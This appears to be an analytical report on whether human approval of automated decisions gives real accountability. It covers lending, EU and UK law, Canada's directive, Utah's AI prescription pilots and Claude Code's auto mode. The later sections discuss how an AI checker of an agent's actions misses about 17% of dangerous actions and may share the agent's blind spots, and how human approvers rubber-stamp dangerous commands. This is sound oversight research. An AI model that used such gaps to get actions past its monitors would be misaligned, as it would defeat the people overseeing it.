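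The premise about legitimacy is plausible, though harder to establish. Green supports it with cases like *Loomis* but doesn't compare what agencies do with and without oversight rules. A defender of those rules could argue that some agencies would have bought the same software anyway and used it without human oversight. Green opposes that too, and would require agencies to show publicly, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it.

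Green also concedes that oversight might improve, citing an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many algorithmic errors. But he adds that even perfect oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. This is a strong point about police surveillance, but it has little bearing on an ordinary business loan, where the main worry is whether the decision is right.

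More recent work brings Green's criticism closer to Aghion and Tirole's. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for officials to defer to software, and that oversight may then become "procedural theater". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that even programmers who mean to review AI-written code carefully have reason to skim it if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Nearly all the evidence on oversight in that work predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks, so it may be a poor guide to how people will supervise them.

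### The moral crumple zone

An approver with little control over a decision can still take a lot of blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens in automated systems. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, while responsibility tends to stay with whoever was at the controls. American aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. When something goes wrong, news reports and official findings focus more on the operator's last actions than on the decisions that left the operator in that position.

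One of her main examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this type of plane but had not reached this one. The official investigation described several causes, while American news coverage emphasised the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

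Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver may have been looking at a phone. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

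These operators made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and that not every automated system creates a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, so it doesn't establish that courts punish the wrong people.

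The closest thing to an approval limit in her article is a 2015 Tesla proposal that would have required drivers to approve an automatic lane change with the turn signal. A lender's approver is in a better position than that driver, or than the pilots of Flight 447, who had less than five minutes to act. A team leader can put a file aside, ask for more documents or refuse the loan without endangering anyone. If they ignore an obvious problem, they deserve at least some of the blame. Green likewise doesn't want operators to be completely immune, but thinks the judgement should depend on whether the system was fit to use and whether it was reasonable to expect the operator to oversee it.

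A moral crumple zone can satisfy every part of Bovens's definition of accountability even if the approver has no real authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) also warns that ceremonial approval can leave people responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

Blame can still be useful, because it raises the approver's stake and so makes them check more, but Aghion and Tirole's equation implies that the gain is small when checking is hard. If the important facts are so hard to obtain that checking is ten times as difficult as in the earlier example, the team leader's best effort with the better recommender is about 0.015, and a penalty that doubles the stake raises it only to about 0.03. The lender would get far more checking by making the facts easier to find.

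## The case that approval counts when the approver can really refuse

Approvers who have little control over a decision usually lack something specific, such as time or a way to check the facts, which their organisation can often supply. A third view of approval limits therefore holds that a signature makes the approver accountable if they have the power to refuse, the competence to judge the case, some information that doesn't come from the recommender, enough time, and no reason to fear a penalty for refusing. On this view, defenders and critics of limits would each be right about different signatures, even within one bank.

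### What each condition requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) supply much of the theory in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and identify four things a person needs in order to do that reliably. *Causal power* is the ability to change the outcome, and *epistemic access* is knowing enough to recognise a risk and work out how to avert it. *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly.

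The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on these four conditions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It also lists common assumptions about oversight that it thinks are wrong, including that the people who supervise software really have the authority to decide. These supervisors may have a formal right to override a recommendation but be afraid to use it, especially if the software might later prove right. They may also feel unqualified to question a system that works on highly specialised data.

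A power to refuse is real only if a refusal changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Suppose a well-trained team leader at the invented lender refuses a loan after a careful review, and the system offers the file to one colleague after another until somebody approves it. The team leader can review the loan properly but can't stop it. Oversight was similarly limited in 2020, when Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to set school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

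Judges have plenty of power, so their problems with software are more likely to involve competence, the ability to judge both the case and the software's advice. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how much weight to give them. In some cases they followed its advice uncritically.

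Independent information means at least one way of learning about the case that doesn't pass through the recommender. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how an approver can lose it without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. A warning that the forecast depends on one supplier might disappear along the way. The executive may have the power, skill and time to refuse, but no longer has the fact that would justify refusing. Hill's account is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. It suggests that the lender could check whether a team leader can open the borrower's bank statements or sees only the software's summary.

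Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see a system's answer first tend to notice evidence that fits it. An approver who writes down a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation is more likely to form an independent view.

Social media moderators most obviously lack time. A moderator may know the rules and have the power to restore or remove a post, yet have only seconds to assess whether it is harmful. The EDPS also describes distressing material and poor working conditions, so more time would not solve everything. Sterz and colleagues add that extreme time pressure can also remove the power to refuse, if the chance to override passes before anyone can act.

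The EDPS's example for the last condition is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used tax data to claim back welfare payments between 2016 and 2019. It says that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the debt notices, but that managers' targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. The scheme had also removed much of the manual checking that staff used to do, so it doesn't illustrate the last condition alone. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and too little training. Failures often involve several missing conditions at once, so restoring one may achieve little.

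A penalty for refusing can be as small as extra paperwork. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept a bad recommendation if they doubt they can explain the override. If a team leader can approve a loan with one click but must write a page of reasons to refuse it, the lender is penalizing refusals. Requiring the same explanation for either decision would remove that penalty.

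Removing penalties still doesn't guarantee that approvers will want to refuse. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness without anyone having to punish them. Fitting intentions therefore require more than the absence of a penalty. If a lender pays team leaders by the number of loans they approve, it creates a problem that training will not remove.

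### Who is responsible when a condition is missing

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that fitting intentions then make the responsible person effective. On this view, two approvers can differ in responsibility even when their signatures look identical. Suppose two team leaders each approve a loan to a borrower with large undisclosed debts. One had the bank statements and a free hour but didn't bother to look. The other had no access to the statements. The first was responsible for catching the debts and failed to do it. The second wasn't responsible for catching them, although they may have to explain why they signed without asking for the evidence.

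Responsibility can also be shared. If the second team leader's manager decided to hide the statements to save time, the manager had power over the risk and probably knew enough to see it. Sharing responsibility answers Elish's moral crumple zone better than excusing every operator, because it leads us to question whoever controlled the missing condition.

Penalties are harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so a team leader who would lose a bonus by refusing still has causal power. The EDPS treats fear of consequences as a lack of perceived agency. Which description fits probably depends on the size of the penalty. Losing part of a bonus is a poor excuse for approving an obviously fraudulent loan, but the near-certain loss of a job is at least a partial excuse.

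The theory is hard to use as a test because it requires "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions without saying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open deliberately, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But if a trained, unhurried approver misses an error, one can always say that their knowledge was insufficient, so nothing an approver does could prove the theory wrong. The four conditions are useful for finding out why an approval failed, but they don't predict how many errors an approver will catch. An organisation can also claim that its own approvers meet these conditions, unless a court or regulator can disagree.

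### European law and the token gesture

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that organisations using an exception still need safeguards, which usually include a chance to contest the decision with a human.

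An organisation could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by employing someone to click "approve". European data protection regulators ruled this out in their 2018 guidelines, under which a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This legal test included much of the conditional view years before Sterz and colleagues set out their version.

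The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023 in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had investigated the cases, and a lower court had accepted that in 2021. The appeal court required Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed, and decided that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Other courts have been more willing to accept a signature as sufficient.

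In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a decision can be made before the file reaches an approver. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

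This is a problem for approval limits because a team leader may hold every formal power over a loan, but if the lender nearly always follows the score, the legally important decision may already have been made. The court did not say exactly how much reliance is too much. The EDPS similarly says that an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, though it stresses that its paper is not legal interpretation.

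In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a system that deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, no person reviewed these deactivations. The authority said that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has appealed. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*,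 a company spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews.

The fine came to almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which gives other companies a good reason to put a person in the process. The 2023 judgment is more useful as guidance on what that person should do. Liability falls on the company, so neither case makes an individual approver accountable. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so most of a bank's business lending falls outside it.

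### The British test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

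The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained that phrase in draft guidance in March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
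- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision, before it takes effect, with a record of how the person took part. Occasional spot checks don't qualify, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't qualify either, so the people who set the invented lender's automatic band don't count as involved in any particular loan. A person can still be meaningfully involved when a machine starts the process. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clock flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

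Britain's new law reduces the temptation to fake an approval. Under the EU rule, a company with no exception available can't fully automate a significant decision, so it has a strong reason to add a person and claim that the person decides. A British company can more often let the software decide openly, if it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain a human review. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Some temptation also remains, because a company that claims meaningful human involvement avoids the safeguards for automated decisions.

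Practice seems to fall well short of the test. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and it planned to publish the final version that summer, but in November Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code that courts will have to take into account will follow, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

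The regulator has also begun to apply the idea to AI agents. In October 2026 it said it expected approval thresholds proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). These thresholds are approval limits based on risk, and they will raise the same questions about whoever has to approve the actions above them.

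### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness are generally high-risk. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even against other evidence. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

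Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final text of the Act with their own conditions. The text covered the overseer's power and knowledge well, but little in it directly matched their condition on the overseer's intentions. They also noticed that it lists understanding the system's output but not its input. A team leader could interpret a credit score correctly and still not know that the software had used the wrong person's income.

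| Condition | European guidelines on Article 22 | ICO's draft criteria | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Ability to override or stop the system |
| Competence | Required | Training and qualifications | Competence and training |
| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Ability to interpret the output |
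| Time to review | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| No penalty for refusing | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed, though "support" might cover it |

A court could treat time and freedom from penalties as part of "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. But an organisation that follows these lists item by item could satisfy them with a trained, authorised reviewer who has 40 seconds per case and a target for approvals. Also, none of the lists clearly requires information from outside the system.

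The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If each person would catch half of all false matches and they work independently, a quarter get past both. If the second person sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, half get through, the same as with one reviewer. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake if they both trust the software too much, as the London police officers in Green's survey did. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can get someone detained.

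When the Act became law in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. A lender therefore needs to know whether the delay took effect before relying on the original date.

### Whether the conditions can survive a heavy workload

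Meeting these conditions takes time, and organisations often use software to save time. Each of the invented lender's three team leaders receives 300 recommendations a month, which leaves about half an hour for each one. Suppose that a proper review, with the original documents, takes two hours. Together, the team leaders can then properly review about 225 loans a month, and they sign the other 675 without a proper review. The lender would need 12 team leaders to properly review all 900. Reviewing the 9,000 small loans in the same way would take about 120 more people.

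The objection is correct about the cost, but that is a reason to doubt the 675 signatures rather than to relax the conditions. The lender can't reasonably keep three team leaders and describe all 900 loans as approved by a person. It could hire more reviewers, make the documents quicker to check, or admit that software decides most of these loans and give borrowers a way to contest the result.

Sterz and colleagues also suggest using a tool to select the cases that need review. In recruitment, for example, it might leave out applications that the software had clearly assessed fairly. This could save a lot of work, but the selection has to rest on something other than the recommender's own confidence, which may be misplaced. Reviewing a random sample avoids that problem, although, as the EDPS points out, the review then comes after the decisions have taken effect. The lender can use a sample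 to find out that its software is getting worse, but this won't stop bad loans outside the sample.

A deeper version of the objection is Green's claim that people judge algorithms badly whatever the rules are. If he is right, spending two hours on each loan might help very little, and the only way to find out is to measure how many errors approvers catch.

### What seniority adds

Seniority brings the power to refuse larger amounts, but it doesn't guarantee the other conditions and can make some of them harder to meet. The head of credit may not have examined a borrower's accounts for ten years and may never have used the current software. They have only five files a day to review, but they also have a department to run.

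Information often degrades most, because a file tends to pick up summaries as it moves up an organisation. In an invented example, if each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping a particular warning, the warning has about a 51% chance of surviving three rewrites. Hill's process could leave the most powerful approver with the least reason to refuse in this way. Hill doesn't blame hierarchy as such. A short summary can keep every important assumption, including one that would be hard to find in a long report.

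Seniority brings advantages besides power. Senior people have often seen more loans go wrong. They are also harder to punish for a refusal, and they can demand the original documents from people who would ignore the same request from a junior colleague. But these advantages help only if the senior approver uses them. A junior analyst who has read the borrower's bank statements, and whose refusal the head of credit will support, may be a better approver for a £400,000 loan than a head of credit who has read only the summary.

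## The case for approving the system rather than each decision

The hypothetical lender's three team leaders can properly review only about 225 of the 900 loans that reach them each month. The lender could hold someone accountable for how its software decides the other 675 instead of collecting signatures on them. On this fourth view of approval limits, people are accountable for a system's rules, thresholds and error rates, while software checks individual decisions and auditors re-examine a sample. Green's demand that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it rests on a similar idea.

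The lender already made one decision of this kind when it set its automatic band at £25,000. The 9,000 small loans in that band add up to £72 million a month, so whoever set it made a far larger decision than the head of credit makes on any £400,000 loan. A table of limits for single loans wouldn't show this. If the lender treated the whole band as one commitment, the decision would probably belong to the board.

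### From deployment to withdrawal

Someone with enough authority first approves the software for use, after seeing how it performs on cases with known results. They also decide what it may do unattended, which at the lender means loans up to £25,000. The approval should include the error rate the lender will accept. Without that figure, nobody can say later whether the software is doing worse than the approver agreed to.

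The lender then monitors complaints and missed payments across all the loans. Many bad loans take a year to show up this way, so it also needs people to re-examine a random sample of recent ones. Suppose it accepts that 2% of loans will be bad and re-examines 300 of the 9,000 each month. It should find about six bad loans. If it suspends the software whenever it finds 11 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the true rate doubles to 4%, it will have about a two-in-three chance of catching the problem each month.

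At two hours a loan, reviewing the sample takes four full-time reviewers, while reviewing every small loan would take about 120. But in the first month at the higher rate, the software approves about 360 bad loans instead of 180, and the reviewers see only about 12 of them. The sample therefore gives the lender a fairly reliable warning about the system but almost no protection against any particular bad loan.

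The final step is to withdraw permission, in whole or in part, when the results are worse than the approver accepted. The approver can then answer questions about what error rate they expected, when they learned that the actual rate had risen above it, and what they did next.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has used a version of this arrangement since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that recommends decisions as well as software that makes them, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official click "approve", whereas the word "solely" in European law gives organizations a reason to try this. Some important decisions fall outside the directive, including those of the Canada Revenue Agency and many in national security.

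The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, which a department answers before using a system. It gives points for factors such as sensitive data, effects on people's rights and decisions that are hard to reverse. The score puts the system into one of four levels, which determine who must approve it and whether a person must make the final decision in each case.

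| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Who approves the system | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---:|---|---|
| I: little or none | 0–25% | Assistant deputy minister | The system |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Assistant deputy minister | The system |
| III: high | 51–75% | Deputy head, who runs the department | A person |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | A person |

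The last two columns follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which proposed wording for the current version of the directive. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no specific approval for systems at Levels I and II. These are the systems that may decide alone, so the proposal added an approver for systems whose individual decisions had none.

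The proposal also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff overrode the system, and to use those records to correct problems. From Level II upwards, at least one outside expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. A significant change, such as using the system on a different group of people, requires a new assessment, but retraining the model doesn't unless it significantly affects what the system can do. Someone has to judge whether the effect is significant, and even a small drop in accuracy could harm many people in a large programme.

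At Levels III and IV, the directive still depends on a person who can refuse in practice, and a minister's approval of the system won't give that person the means to refuse. The Canadian scheme therefore adds accountability for the system and keeps individual approval for the most serious decisions.

### Reducing review as results come in

Canada's levels generally stay fixed until a new assessment, but a pilot in Utah reduces human review as the number of patients grows. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue new acne prescriptions to adults in the state. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the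 next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them. Reports differ on the last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10%.

Several features of the pilot suit this approach. The AI can choose among only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It refers a patient to a physician if it isn't confident enough to recommend a treatment. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla can therefore discover a poor choice within weeks, much sooner than a lender usually discovers a bad loan.

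The first 500 patients can reveal common mistakes but may not reveal rare ones. If a serious problem affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will have it. A 10% sample can also be too small. If the AI issues 200 prescriptions in a month and 1% are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes. At 2,000 prescriptions a month, the chance falls to 13%, because the reviewer checks 200 of them. Utah would learn more by requiring a minimum number of reviews than a minimum percentage.

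Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours and report how often physicians agree with the AI, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The agreement rate may be inflated if physicians see the AI's choice first. It would be more informative if some reviewers chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians reviewed the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The early results were favourable, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*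 reports that the state has since begun an independent review. The state's medical licensing board had complained that nobody consulted it about Doctronic, and the state removed two drugs from that pilot. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Patient numbers alone are a weak reason to relax review, because a pilot can reach its 500th patient whether or not the earlier patients did well. Utah has set a better condition for two other health pilots, whose companies must get written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

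International guidance on AI agents includes many of the same steps. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing agents, alongside validated deployment, runtime assurance, auditability and the ability to interrupt an agent. For research on how AI affects mental health, it recommends gradual introduction, as in clinical trials. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so people may struggle to verify the supervision. An organisation that relaxes approval because its monitoring looks good therefore needs a way to check the monitoring.

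### Letting software approve the software

Anthropic has handed many individual approvals to software in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent asks its user before it runs commands or changes files, and users accept 93% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many requests. Some users turn the requests off, which removes the protection they provide.

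In auto mode, the agent may read files and edit those in the current project without any check, because users can review the edits later. A second AI model checks riskier actions before they take effect. It is supposed to block anything the user hasn't authorised, even if the action would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete versions of the code stored on a shared server. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the matter goes to the user.

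An automated checker can't answer to anyone for what it lets through. The people who configured it can, because they had to choose between missed dangers and needless interruptions. Anthropic's checker makes a quick judgement and then reasons more carefully about whatever it has flagged. The results show what the second stage gained and lost:

| Checker | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
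|---|---:|---:|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. That may be a sensible choice, and a named person could defend it to a customer or an auditor. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic says that auto mode is much safer than having no checks but arguably worse than careful approval of every action. A user who reads only half of the requests, and catches every danger in that half, still misses the dangers in the other half. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, such as live systems that other people depend on. Canada also keeps personal approval where a mistake could do the most damage.

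The checker may also miss some of the agent's errors because both are versions of Claude and may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions are dangerous and an independent checker catches 83% of those. Dangerous actions that get through then make up about 0.34% of all actions. If the checker always misses half of the dangerous actions and catches 83% of the rest, the figure is about 1.2%, more than three times as high.

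Anthropic tries to make the checker more independent by hiding the agent's explanations, so that they can't persuade it to approve an action. When the company included those explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions, the checker did worse at spotting unauthorised actions. But hiding them can't give the checker information that neither model has. Anthropic also took its 52 test cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any danger that nobody noticed. A random sample, examined by people who can look at the original evidence, is more likely to find such cases.

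### Answering to the person who was harmed

Suppose the lender's software refuses a shopkeeper £20,000 because it has confused her with another borrower. The head of credit can show that the software makes mistakes in only 2% of cases, but that doesn't explain the refusal or give her the loan. She needs someone who can reopen her case, correct it and tell her why the answer has changed.

A good appeal process can provide this without a person approving every loan in advance. At Level II and above, the wording proposed for Canada's directive would require that people refused a benefit or service be told the main reasons. It would also require a timely, effective and easy-to-use way to challenge decisions. Britain's right to a human review serves the same purpose. The reviewer may never learn why the software made its mistake, but they can answer for the new decision.

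Appeals work less well for people who don't know anything went wrong. A borrower who receives a loan they can't afford is unlikely to complain that the lender approved it. Appeals also come too late to prevent irreversible harm, which is a good reason for Canada to count reversibility when it sets the impact level.

Responsibility for Nolla's prescriptions is less clear. Each one carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, so a patient could reasonably believe the clinician made the decision. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) preserves the right of physically harmed patients to seek remedies from Nolla under any law the agreement hasn't waived. The same clause protects claims by other parts of the state but leaves out the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws. A patient might therefore win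 compensation from the company without any clinician having to explain the prescription to the regulator.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's important actions should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. Naming a system owner mainly helps with the first, so an organisation that offers only an error rate and an owner's name still needs to address the other two.

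### When system approval becomes a formality

The person who approves a system can rubber-stamp it too. Under Canada's proposed wording, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme is responsible for completing the assessment and, at Levels I and II, also approves the system for use. One person therefore both proposes and approves the system, which Fama and Jensen thought organisations should avoid. Outside review helps at Level II but isn't required at Level I.

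The department's own answers also help determine who has to approve the system. Suppose a system scores 95 of 169 points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department answers well enough on separate questions about its safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the score. That lowers the score to about 48% and moves the system to Level II, where the deputy head no longer has to approve it and no person has to make the final decision. Rewarding good safeguards makes sense, but a department can get the same reduction by answering optimistically as by improving its safeguards.

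The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so the less a department knows about its system, the safer the system may appear. The British Treasury does the opposite with uncertain project costs, and Canada could do the same by scoring unknown answers as high risk until the department finds them.

Canadian departments must publish their assessments, which is a partial remedy because journalists, experts and affected people can question the answers. One approval is also easier to examine thoroughly than 9,000 signatures. Before accepting that approval, auditors can require seeded-error tests, which place deliberately flawed cases among real ones.

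Withdrawing permission may be harder than granting it. If the lender switches off its software because the error rate has risen, it will need those 120 reviewers for the small loans, and it won't have kept them on staff. The executive who can formally suspend the system may therefore have little real authority over it. Smaller steps would be easier, such as lowering the automatic limit from £25,000 to £10,000 or pausing loans to new customers. The lender needs to plan for the extra work before it approves the software.

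## Whether approvers catch the system's mistakes

The choice between approving each decision and approving the system depends heavily on how many mistakes approvers catch. The estimate of what review saves the invented lender was based on a guess that a reviewer catches half of the bad loans. In August 2026, Anthropic published a measurement from a very different setting, where the share caught was about one in seven.

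### A dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Each time Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the agent is the recommender and its user is the approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these small approvals. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was measuring.

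They refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that can replace these requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In a sample this large, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also compared the two answers command by command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through | Total |
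|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little protection if an organisation had left the obvious dangers to software and relied on them to catch the rest. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, about 5%, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

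The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit probably explains some of the drop. Some may also occur because people who click through quickly would be more likely to get that far.

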